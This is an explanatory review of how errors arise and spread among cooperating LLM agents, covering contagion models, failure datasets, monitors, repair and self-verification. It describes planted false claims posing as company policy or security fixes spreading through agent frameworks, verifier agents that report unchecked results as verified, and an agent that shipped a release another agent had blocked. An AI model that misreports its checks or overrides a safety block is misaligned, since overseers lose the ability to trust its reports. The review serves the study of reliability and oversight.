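# Detecting errors in LLM agent collaboration: self-verification, anomaly detection and the limits of detection alone

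## How errors arise and spread among cooperating agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. An agent is an LLM that works in steps. It chooses an action, often a call to a tool such as a web search, reads the result, and repeats this until the task is done. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task, dividing roles or exchanging messages. Each agent has its own context, which is the text its model takes as input. An agent's intermediate reasoning consists of the claims, plans and partial results it produces before the final answer. Other agents build on this reasoning, including any errors in it.

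Most systems use one of a few arrangements. In some, an orchestrator assigns subtasks to specialist agents and combines their results. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a debate, the agents read each other's answers over several rounds and try to agree.

Suppose a company asks a chain of three agents for a briefing on a city's electric buses. The researcher agent opens a table that lists 1,240 buses ordered and 420 delivered, reads the wrong column, and notes that 1,240 buses are in service. The writer agent puts that number in its opening paragraph. The reviewer agent compares the draft with the notes, finds 1,240 in both, and approves the draft. The draft matches the notes only because the writer agent copied the number from them, and no agent rechecked the table.

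*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies three terms from fault-tolerant computing to agents. A fault is the cause, here the slip between two columns. An error is the wrong belief, plan or state that results inside the run, here the note about 1,240 buses. A failure is a run that ends without doing the task correctly, here by sending out a briefing that gives the fleet as nearly three times its real size. Not every error causes a failure; for example, the note would have done no harm if the briefing had never mentioned fleet size. A failed run can also look successful from outside. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that faulty runs often complete without any hard error signal.

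### What a defence can do

A defence may detect that something is wrong, locate where it went wrong, decide on a response, and repair the damage. These four jobs roughly follow *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which divides the upkeep of agent systems into monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause analysis and resolution. In the bus example, detection is a warning that the briefing looks unreliable. Locating the error means tracing the number from the writer's sentence, where a reader would first notice it, back to the researcher's note. The operator or the software then has to decide whether to ask the researcher again, stop the run, or let it continue. Repair means correcting the note, the sentence, and any percentage the writer calculated from 1,240.

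In self-verification, a model or another copy of it checks the reasoning that the model produced. Examples include asking the researcher agent to reread its note and giving the note to a reviewer that runs on the same model. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises its own answer without outside feedback.

An anomaly detector learns what normal runs look like and scores how far a step, message or run departs from them. It doesn't require the correct answer to a task, so it can be applied widely, but it may miss errors in runs that otherwise look normal. For example, an agent asked how many buses a city owns might copy a number from the wrong column of a table, and the other agents might accept it. The AgentOps survey uses "anomaly" more broadly, for anything that interrupts a task or keeps it from completing effectively, so it would count the misread column as an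 anomaly even if the run was statistically normal.

Either kind of check can raise a flag, or alarm, to signal that a step, message or run is probably wrong. A false alarm is a flag on something sound. A detection-only approach raises flags without changing the run, its messages or its answer. An intervention changes the run in response to a flag, for example by correcting a message, excluding an agent, or restoring an earlier step and continuing from there.

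Stopping a run goes beyond detection and counts as intervention because, even though nothing is rewritten, the run no longer delivers an answer. This prevents an error if the answer would have been wrong, but otherwise it loses a correct answer.

### How a wrong claim spreads

Agents pass each other plain text, in which a checked fact and a guess can look the same. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) describes how a false claim then enters a neighbour's context, is taken there as supporting evidence, reappears in that neighbour's output, and gains credibility with each repetition. The agents come to agree, and they treat their agreement as a sign that they are right. The source of the claim also gets lost along the way. The researcher's note might still name the table, but the writer's sentence gives only the number, so a reader of the finished briefing can't trace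 it back to the column.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which the later stages of a chain committed to a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. In another case, a correct minority view was abandoned after the other agents criticized it.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, turned the process into a model of contagion, and also built a filter on the messages between agents to interrupt it. The model follows a single false claim. An agent has adopted the claim when its output entails it, or when its conclusion would no longer stand if the claim were gone. Mentioning the claim in order to reject it does not count. Write sᵢ(t) for the probability that agent i holds the claim at round t. The average of these values over all agents, S(t), is the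 error coverage. The system has reached false consensus when S(t) stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds. From one round to the next,

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · sⱼ(t))]

where the product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. The parameter δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, whether through self-correction, forgetting or an outside check. The parameter β is the chance that one upstream message carrying the claim leads the reader to adopt it. The square bracket is therefore the chance that at least one such message succeeds.

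In a system whose agents talk directly to one another, the fitted value of β was 0.37. At that value, a reviewer that sees only the researcher's note adopts the 1,240 figure with probability 0.37, and one that also sees the draft adopts it with probability 1 − 0.63², or about 0.60. The formula counts the draft as a second, independent source, which is the same mistake the reviewer makes, because the draft only copies the note and adds no evidence.

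While few agents hold the claim, the equation is nearly linear, and the claim spreads when β · ρ(A) > δ. Here A is the matrix recording which agent reads which, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The spectral radius roughly measures how strongly the network feeds its output back into itself. Three agents that all read one another have ρ(A) = 2, so with the fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, β · ρ(A) is 0.74, well above δ, and the claim spreads easily. Xie and colleagues fitted the equation to four network shapes, and δ was at most 0.025 in all of them, which means that agents almost never dropped the claim after adopting it.

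The inequality does not cover strictly one-way chains. No output in such a chain returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is zero and the inequality predicts no growth, but an error can still pass from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues call the inequality a heuristic for early analysis, and it makes sense to use it that way.

One experiment tested whether ordinary teamwork stops an error by planting one in six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, placed in the standing instructions of the agent that starts the run. In five of the six frameworks, it spread to every agent, even in set-ups with an explicit reviewer or quality-assurance role. In chains, it advanced one agent at a time. In star-shaped systems, where a hub talks to all the workers, the share of agents affected jumped once the hub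 had adopted the claim.

This is a harsh test, because standing instructions carry more authority than a colleague's remark. When the same researchers put a bare false claim into ordinary messages, it almost never reached the final product, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did in 46.7 percent of runs. When they presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it got through in 77 to 100 percent of runs in five frameworks, and in roughly a third to a half in the sixth, CrewAI. Agents therefore resist some errors, but they are much worse at resisting a claim that looks as if it belongs, as a figure in a research note does by default.

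How far an error spreads also depends on where it enters. In the frameworks LangGraph and CrewAI, a claim planted with the supervising agent reached the whole system, while one planted with a worker reached 9.7 percent of it in LangGraph and 15.9 percent in CrewAI. Later corrections leave more to clean up. On average, 1.0 rounds of polluted context had built up before a correction at step 2, and 3.9 before a correction at step 6. These figures measure only the backlog, so they do not show whether late corrections succeed less often.

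### How much the arrangement matters

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements, holding tools, prompts and computing budget equal. The study ran 260 configurations on six benchmarks (sets of test tasks), ranging from web research to software repair. In the independent arrangement, agents work separately and a final step only joins their outputs. In the centralized arrangement, an orchestrator cross-checks results before combining them. In the decentralized arrangement, the agents debate. The hybrid arrangement has an orchestrator but also lets agents talk to each other directly to some extent. The last column of the table below is calculated from the success rates.

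| Arrangement | Trace-level error amplification | Average success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues define the figures 17.2 and 4.4 as the extra computational work that arises from coordination failures between agents, which they estimate from the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in the logs. The figures can't mean how many times more often a system fails, because a single agent failed on 53 percent of the tasks, and no arrangement could fail even twice as often. They are still commonly read that way. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), for example, sets them beside a theorem that defines amplification as a ratio of failure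 probabilities. Kim and colleagues' own introduction adds to the confusion by describing individual mistakes that cascade to the final output.

Kim and colleagues put the true ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. In the table, only the independent arrangement, at 1.18, falls in that range, and the other three stay within a few percent of the single agent. In their statistical model, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own on success. The averages hide large differences between tasks. Central coordination raised success on financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 percent but cut it on a planning task from 56.8 to 28.2 percent. Checking also caught real mistakes, as logical contradictions occurred at a rate of 9.1 percent under an orchestrator and 16.8 percent among independent agents. The study supports the conclusion that agents with no check on each other fail somewhat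 more often, and that a check removes some errors but has drawbacks that, on average, cancel the benefit.

The orchestrator limits the spread of errors here but increases it in the experiments of Xie and colleagues. The two results are consistent because an orchestrator that reads every worker's output can hold back a worker's error, but its own errors reach every agent. Its ability to hold back workers' errors would explain why so few LangGraph agents adopted a claim planted with a worker.

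Researchers disagree about whether better models will solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better across all arrangements. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached near-total consensus with almost no correction, while small models kept substantial independence. Both findings can be true if stronger models make fewer errors but defer more readily to the persuasive errors that remain.

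### Two collections of recorded runs

Researchers can plant errors to study how a claim spreads among agents, but they learn little this way about which errors agents make on their own. Much of the later research on those errors uses two public collections of logs.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, published Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks of realistic research questions. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, one team per question, and the other is Magentic-One, a hand-built team directed by an orchestrator. Each run is labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting that one action would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest is used. In the bus example, the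 labels would be the researcher and the step where it misread the table.

Detecting that a run has failed is easier than finding where it went wrong. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and they were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of the labels before discussing the cases. Models did worse, and the best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent.

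*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into 14 modes in three groups: poor system design, such as agents repeating steps; misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring another's input; and poor verification. Six experts developed this scheme, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), by reading about 150 logs. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled 1,642 runs from seven frameworks. Judged against human labels, about one in six of its labels was wrong, and it missed nearly a quarter of those the humans had given. Three people each labelled a smaller set of 21 runs. The frameworks failed on 41 to 86.7 percent of their tasks, so the collection also includes successful runs.

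In agent logs, Cemri and colleagues found that many verifying agents made only superficial checks, even when they were told to be thorough. One team of agents produced a chess program that passed review because the code compiled, though no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

Wang, Wen and colleagues traced the errors in 95 failed runs to their origins, using 88 runs from Who&When and 7 from the MAST collection. An LLM read the logs under a written protocol, and people have not yet checked a sample of its records. In 74 of the runs, agents kept and reused the wrong state, often despite contrary evidence in the same log. In the Who&When runs, the error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through, and in 37 of the 88 it entered before the step that human annotators labelled decisive. Misread observations like the researcher's were the origin in 10 of the 95 runs. They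 took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with 5 for invented facts.

Misreadings are easy to overlook when failures are classified by symptom. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified 3,211 failed runs. Just 50 of them were enough to identify every broad category, but misread tool output was among the rarest detailed labels. One of the two studies classifies the origin of an error and the other the kind of failure, so a misread table may well be counted under another heading.

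Both older collections record agents built mostly on GPT-4o and its contemporaries, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current systems. Another defect of Who&When, found in a text search by Wang, Wen and colleagues, is that 26 of its 58 Magentic-One runs stopped when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The labels name an agent other than the orchestrator as the cause of the failure in 21 of these runs, although the filter had blocked the orchestrator's request.

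## Why flagging an error does not by itself change the outcome

A flag adds information about a run but does not by itself change what the agents do. Suppose a monitor logs the researcher agent's note about 1,240 buses as suspicious. The writer agent still copies the number, the reviewer agent still approves the draft, and the company receives the same wrong briefing it would have received without the monitor.

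A correct briefing requires much more than a flag. The flag has to come before the briefing goes out, and preferably before the writer calculates anything from the number. It has to point to the note, because a flag on the opening paragraph might only lead the writer to reword that paragraph. It has to reach an agent, program or person with the power to change the run. The response then has to replace every stored copy of the claim that 1,240 buses are in service, while leaving the sound parts of the briefing intact. Failing any one of these conditions is usually enough to lose the benefit of the flag.

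A detection-only approach flags errors but doesn't act on them, so by definition it can't change the outcome of a run, however accurate it is. Experiments can show how often responding to a flagged error changes the outcome.

### One monitor, three responses

In an invented example, 30 of 100 runs would fail without intervention. A monitor flags half of those 30 (15 runs) and 10 percent of the 70 sound runs (7 runs). This is a fairly good monitor, since about two in three of its flags are correct. Whether its flags reduce the number of failures depends on what happens after them.

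| Response to a flag | Right answers | Wrong answers | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log it | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Withhold the answer | 63 | 15 | 22 |
| Attempt a repair | 74.6 | 25.4 | 0 |

The last row shows the result if repair fixes 40 percent of the flagged failures, gaining 6 runs, and breaks 20 percent of the falsely flagged runs, losing 1.4 on average.

Withholding produces the fewest right answers but also the fewest wrong ones, so whether it is the best choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth 1, a withheld answer 0, and a wrong answer −c, then logging is worth 70 − 30c in total, withholding 63 − 15c, and repair 74.6 − 25.4c. Withholding beats logging once c exceeds about 0.47, and repair once c exceeds about 1.12. A company that would lose twice as much from a wrong briefing as it gains from a right one should therefore withhold.

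Weak repair also limits the value of detection in this example. A perfect monitor that caught all 30 failures without a false alarm would raise the number of right answers to 82 if repair still fixed only 40 percent of them. With the original monitor, which misses half the failures, the number would reach 85 if repair always worked and never damaged a right answer.

Wang and colleagues, who traced the errors in 95 failed runs to their origins, use a small probability model to make a similar point about long runs. The model's values are illustrative, not measured. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03. A run that carries an error fails irreversibly with probability 0.05 and returns to a clean state with probability r. If r is 0, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If r is 0.25, about six in ten do, and by the same formula even an r of 0.05 gives about three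 in ten. Detection improves survival in this model only by raising r, so a monitor whose flags never lead to a repair has no effect.

### Flags that come late or point to the wrong step

A monitor that checks only the end result can't warn anyone in time. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of how agents degrade over long tasks, found that the first error tends to come early and that accuracy per step never recovers. The steps between that error and the end result look normal when read one at a time. The study recommends checking individual steps wherever a check takes few resources.

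Monitors that read unfinished runs can do better, though many still warn very late. *PrefixGuard* (2026) trains a monitor to warn during a run, using examples labelled only by their final outcome. The baseline monitors' alerts came just before the run ended, with an average lead of 0.03 to 0.12 on the study's scale, compared with 0.15 to 0.39 for PrefixGuard. Training the monitor to look further ahead lengthened the lead but didn't consistently help it catch more failures.

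Other systems leave plenty of time to act after a warning. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) found that, in runs that went on to fail, 54.5, 63.8 and 46.8 percent of all tokens were processed after the first warning, across three levels of tasks. In a pilot on ten tasks, a warning about a loop made the agents vary their searches, and a warning about missing evidence made them open a source before answering. Eight of the ten runs ended with a usable answer, but those answers were not necessarily correct and only one of the failed runs had drawn a warning, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether responding to warnings this way works.

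A timely flag may still point to the wrong agent or step. The automated methods that Zhang and colleagues tested on the Who&When runs rarely found the decisive step. Models named the responsible agent most accurately when they read the whole log at once, but found the step most accurately when they read the log piece by piece. Newer tools have improved on this. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that its system, AgentScope, found the right step in 28 to 31 percent of cases on another dataset, compared with 2 to 4 percent for a plain model judge, but roughly seven in ten of its answers were still wrong. On the long Magentic-One runs in Who&When, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found many predictions more than 30 steps from the labelled error.

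*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) offers the explanation that later steps inherit an earlier mistake and can look worse than the mistake itself. A method that scores each step separately therefore tends to pick a consequence of the mistake rather than the mistake itself. In the bus briefing, a claim that the city has replaced most of its diesel fleet might look stranger than the researcher's short note. The paper's method uses the model's attention patterns, which roughly show which earlier text each step drew on, to shift suspicion back towards the source.

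A model can do little with a warning that doesn't locate the error. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a handoff in which one agent drafts an answer and a second agent reviews it using its own evidence. When the draft was wrong, telling the second agent the exact location of the error improved accuracy most. A generic warning helped less, and a warning with the wrong location did not help. Telling the second agent to put the evidence first also did not stop wrong drafts from overriding answers it could have got right alone. The researchers knew in advance which drafts were wrong, so a real detector would do no better and probably worse.

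Even a correctly placed flag doesn't contain the information needed to correct the error. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of errors in reasoning models, points out that an anomaly in a model's internal state cannot supply a missing fact. A flag on the researcher's note doesn't contain the number 420, so an agent has to open the table again to find it.

### Flags that reach nobody able to act

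*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organizations and kept their files private from each other. One of the 20 kinds of failure it describes is detection without consequence. In one run, a shopping agent noticed that a merchant claimed to be out of stock while a warehouse list showed units available, but it gave up on the purchase anyway. In another, an escrow agent recorded that two tracking numbers conflicted, then held the buyer's money indefinitely instead of refunding it.

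These agents had the authority to act and didn't use it. In a software release, a security agent lacked that authority. It found a malicious package and marked the release as blocked, but nothing in the system enforced the mark, and the agent in charge of the release shipped the code. The flag was early, correct and specific, and it would have stopped the release if the release software had required the security agent's approval to continue.

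Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source without being made to. Such checks happened only where the system forced them, for example through an automated comparison that failed a round when two outputs differed too much. A check like this can stop the work as well as detect a problem. The scenarios were harsher than ordinary teamwork because they included competing interests and secret instructions to cover things up. The researchers make claims about which failures occur, not how often they occur.

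### Flags and responses in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed record of how agents in failing runs respond to flags and evidence of errors. For each of their 95 failed runs, the annotating model recorded the earliest error that led to the failure, any evidence against it in the log, any flag, and any response.

In 68 runs (72 percent), the log contained an observation or message that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 32 of those, the contradicting evidence was present as soon as the error arose. An agent acted on the evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence as input, but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but did not act on it. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated and still reported the gyms as verified. These two groups make up 88 percent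 of the runs with evidence.

Explicit flags were less common, with an agent, tool or verifier flagging a deviation in 29 runs (31 percent). The erring agent or its orchestrator raised the flag in 17 of these runs, a tool or verifier in 9, and another agent in 3. In another 14 runs, an agent expressed uncertainty, for instance by asking for a claim to be verified, but nobody followed up. There was some response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it.

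The response to a flagged loop can leave the underlying error in place. In Magentic-One, the orchestrator keeps a progress ledger, which records whether the team is advancing and can flag repetition. Partly for this reason, flags appeared in 41 percent of the Magentic-One runs, compared with 25 percent of the runs by automatically assembled teams. After a flag, the new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that caused the loop. Suppose the researcher agent wrongly believes that the bus operator publishes a monthly fleet report, and its searches find nothing. The ledger correctly flags the repetition, but the orchestrator only tells the agent to try another search engine, where it looks for the same nonexistent report.

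An alternative is to restore the agent to its state just before the error. The annotating model labeled 35 of the 95 runs as ones where this would have been enough. In 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions. In the other 4, the error had spread to state shared between agents, which restoring one agent doesn't fix. The misread bus table would probably count among the 35, if the researcher reads the right column the second time.

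The study also examined which controls could have both detected each error and reached the state it affected. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored qualified in 74 percent of runs, requirements fixed at the start of the task in 67 percent, and checking beliefs against the environment before acting on them in 43 percent. Saved checkpoints qualified in just one run, because saving a copy of the state does not detect errors. Although the judge qualified in the most runs, it can only detect an error and depends on something else to remove it.

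The absence of any complete repair follows from how the study selected errors. All 95 runs had failed, and the study looked in each for an error whose consequences lasted to the end, which excluded any error that agents had fully repaired. Agents did repair other errors in these runs. In 11 runs, the study placed the origin of the failure later than the step that human annotators had labelled decisive, and in most of these the agents had repaired the labelled error before failing because of another one. The results therefore show that contradicting evidence, and to a lesser extent flags, are common in runs that fail anyway, but they don't show how often a response to a flag succeeds.

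Anthropic's Claude annotated the runs. Its choice of origin fell within one step of the human label in 59 percent of the Who&When runs, but the study has no human check of its other judgments. Nobody re-ran the tasks with the suggested controls in place, so the figures of 35 runs for restoring and 74 percent for an independent judge are estimates of what might have helped.

### When a flag leads to a repair

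Measuring how often a response to a flag succeeds requires giving agents a flag and a chance to act on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) did this with coding agents, using 280 chains of 20 programming requests built from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Each request builds on code the agent wrote for earlier ones, and hidden tests checked the code after every request. The ten models tested included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the results are a much better guide to current systems than the older logs in Who&When.

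Without feedback, the agents completed an average of 51 percent of the chains. In a second condition, they were told whenever a request failed verification, but not why, and had one chance to repair the code. Completion rose to 59 percent. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across models and was statistically clear for seven of the ten. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, later requests failed no more often than on code that had always been correct. Giving agents a fresh start on the same code without the message did not help, so the flag itself contributed to the improvement.

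This is good evidence that even a bare flag can change the outcome if it arrives before the next piece of work and goes to an agent that can rewrite the code. But the hidden tests were far more reliable than most monitors, and more than half of the mistakes remained after a repair round. For two of the models, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, repeating the flag raised the share of mistakes repaired from 30 percent after one round to between 54 and 59 percent after eight. Naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of bare rejection, which fits the finding of Gong and colleagues that a correct location helps more than a general warning.

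Agents also often fail to repair errors they discover themselves. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. They identified the first complete solution in each run, tested whether it was correct, and compared the result with the agent's own check. On average, the agents detected 61 percent of wrong solutions and repaired 49 percent of those they detected. Together, these averages suggest that the agents detected and repaired only about three in ten wrong solutions. The repair rate ranged from 24 percent for the weakest agent to 76 percent for the strongest, and it correlated almost perfectly with final accuracy. This does not prove that better repair caused the higher accuracy, because a more capable model is likely to be better at both.

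Matching the response to the kind of error can improve it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* suggests checking the evidence when agents seem about to agree too early, and asking again when an agent answers that it doesn't know. In the loop example, a flag that identified an unsupported belief might have led the orchestrator to ask whether the fleet report existed.

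Intervention can also harm work that needed no repair. In the coding experiment, the repair rounds raised by 3 to 9 points the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke, and Gong and colleagues found that removing correct drafts lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points. Some flags are accurate but unnecessary. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes an agent that has already established which of two products fits the budget, yet keeps switching between their pages. A detector can rightly flag the repetition, but the agent may resolve it by continuing with the task, in which case intervening adds overhead and risk with no benefit.

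### What a detector can do without repairing anything

A detector can be useful even if no one tries to repair the errors it finds. It can be used to decide which answers to withhold, alert a person when to look, help choose among finished runs, or guide later debugging. Most of these uses require more than detection.

Withholding an answer is an intervention, just as stopping a run is. Statisticians have studied it for decades as selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that estimates the error rate at each threshold on a set of test questions, adds a safety margin for chance, and picks the lowest threshold that keeps the result within the user's limit on errors. If the test questions resemble the real ones, the error rate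 among released answers will, with high probability, stay below that limit.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) argues that developers should report accuracy together with coverage (the share of questions answered) and the rate of wrong answers given, because a system can look accurate by refusing almost everything. In the example of 100 runs, withholding answers reduces wrong answers from 30 to 15 and raises accuracy among delivered answers from 70 to 81 percent, but it also reduces coverage to 78 percent.

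A separate detector may also work as well as abstention training for deciding when to withhold an answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent advantage of abstention training came mostly from better answers, not from better decisions about when to answer. Agents left to decide for themselves when to act often choose badly. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 paired tasks that measured whether a model both acted when it should and held back when it should. Scores ranged from 33.0 to 59.5 percent, with the highest from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The models were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to provide information.

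For agents, the timing of the withholding also matters. A chatbot's user can discard a bad answer, but an agent may already have sent the email or made the payment. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues for abstention during a run on these grounds, and adds that agents usually fill gaps in their knowledge silently, which gives people no chance to step in. A flag that pauses the run before an irreversible action gives them that chance.

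Alerting a person is only detection if the run continues unchanged. It becomes an intervention when the software pauses the run or the person corrects it. In the 100-run example, if a reviewer received the 22 flagged answers and returned correct answers for 18 of them, the total would rise to 81 correct answers, more than automatic repair achieves. The reviewer would have to spend time on all 22 runs, including 7 that were already correct.

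In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 participants to complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily recognized faults that made a check fail visibly. When defective code passed the checks, they often missed the problem while feeling confident. Many had run only generic checks, and some misread evidence of the defect. A monitor's flag could alert people to such defects, although the study didn't test this. It would help most if it specified what to examine.

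The flag also has to reach someone who is paying attention. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents work and mainly reviewed the finished output. A flag raised during a run may therefore go unread until the run is over, unless it pauses the agent. Review time is limited as well. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by just 0.3 points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability target, one needed human review for 39.2 percent of its work and the other for 29.6 percent.

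When a system runs the same task several times, it can use a detector's scores to help choose which result to deliver. This is also an intervention, because it changes the answer the user receives, but it does not change the runs themselves.

Detection alone is most clearly useful in debugging. Developers can use flagged logs to find which tool returns confusing tables or which instructions agents ignore, and a fix may improve thousands of later runs. *AgentForesight* (2026), which proposes auditing agents while they work, objects that analysis after a failure finds the decisive error too late to save the run. That delay matters little when the goal is to prevent the next failure. The flag still has to lead the developer to the right step, or they may rewrite the writer agent's instructions when the researcher agent made the mistake.

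## What models catch and miss when they check their own reasoning

Developers can add self-verification with a single prompt, without needing a correct answer to compare against. How many errors it catches depends largely on whether the model, or the copy that checks its work, repeats the original mistake when it reviews the same material.

Many experiments ask a model to revise its answers and count how many end up right, which measures noticing and fixing errors together. This count can understate how well a model notices errors if it replaces one wrong answer with another, or overstate it if the model solves the problem afresh and corrects an error it never noticed. A proper test of noticing measures both the share of errors the checker flags and the share of sound work it flags by mistake, since a checker that rejects everything would flag every error.

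### Four ways to check

| Check | Input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | The question and the model's own answer | A critique, usually followed by a new answer | Two extra calls to the model per round |
| Comparing samples | The same question, asked several times | A majority answer, or a consistency score for each claim | One call per sample, plus any calls to compare them |
| Auditing steps | Each step, the steps before it and the available evidence | A list of faulty steps, with the fault in each | Several drafts, plus repeated rounds of auditing |
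| Review by another copy | The finished work, in a fresh session | A list of suspected errors | One call per review |

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a common form of re-reading, in which the model answers a question, reviews its answer, and then answers again with the review in its context. Re-reading is best suited to catching slips, such as arithmetic mistakes, and contradictions between passages that the model can see at once. It helps little with the error in the bus briefing, because a researcher agent that rereads only its own note has nothing to compare the number 1,240 with. If the table is still in its context, the agent can check it, but it may read the same wrong column again.

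A model can also answer the same question several times, with some randomness, and compare the results. Self-consistency takes the most common answer. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, tests whether the other answers support each sentence of the first one. Both methods assume that guesses vary from one answer to the next, while answers based on knowledge stay the same. If the researcher agent reads the table five times and reports 1,240 twice and 420 three times, the disagreement is a useful warning. If a confusing heading leads it to report 1,240 all five times, there is no warning, and the agreement makes the wrong number look more reliable.

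Sampling several answers helps most when a model's errors vary from one answer to the next. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 solve GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A single answer was right 76.7 percent of the time, and the majority answer among nine was right 88.2 percent of the time. A debate in which copies of the model read each other's answers also used nine responses, but reached only 83.0 percent.

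Repeated answers add much less on rough numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.906 between the errors of two answers from the same small model, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. If the correlation is ρ, n answers carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so 30 answers from one model carried about as much as 1.1 independent ones. Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of this correlation, because they make every answer look wrong in the same direction.

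The third method checks reasoning before the agent acts on it. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVER, a system in which one model writes four drafts of its reasoning under different instructions, such as to start from evidence or from assumptions. SAVER picks two drafts that differ in structure and audits their steps for six kinds of fault: missing assumptions, unmet preconditions, unjustified inferences, circular reasoning, contradictions and overgeneralizations. For each fault, the audit identifies the step and sets a test that the repair must pass. The system alternates between auditing and repair until no faults remain or it reaches ten rounds. In one example, a source gave an arena's capacity as 3,500 to 4,000 seats, and a draft estimated 3,700. The audit flagged this as an unjustified inference, and the agent then took the exact figure from a source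 it had retrieved.

An audit like this can find a gap in the reasoning even when the final answer is right. Yuan and colleagues tested SAVER on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. With a small Llama model, the audit flagged 46.4 percent of steps as unsupported when the model answered directly and 9.1 percent when it used SAVER. The same audit also guided the repairs, so these figures leave out any faults it can't detect. SAVER raised the share of correct answers from 34.8 to 43.7 percent, but a version without the audit reached 43.8 percent, so the audit made no difference to accuracy.

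Another copy of the model can review work without seeing the conversation that produced it, since the earlier reasoning might lead the reviewer to the same conclusion. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. A fresh session found 27 percent of the errors, and a review in the original conversation found 28 percent. A larger share of the fresh session's findings were correct, but the overall difference was small enough to be chance. Asking for a second review in the same conversation gave significantly worse results than a fresh session.

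The fresh sessions detected some kinds of error more often than others. They caught 48 percent of factual errors and 37 percent of internal contradictions, but only 19 percent of missing functions and 13 percent of failures to handle the context in which the work would be used. A reviewer can compare a wrong sentence with what it knows or with another sentence, but when something is missing, there is no sentence to compare. The fresh sessions also did not see the original request, so they had little chance of noticing that a piece of work answered the wrong question. Giving the reviewer the request makes such an error detectable, but a reviewer that is a copy of the writer may misread the request in the same way.

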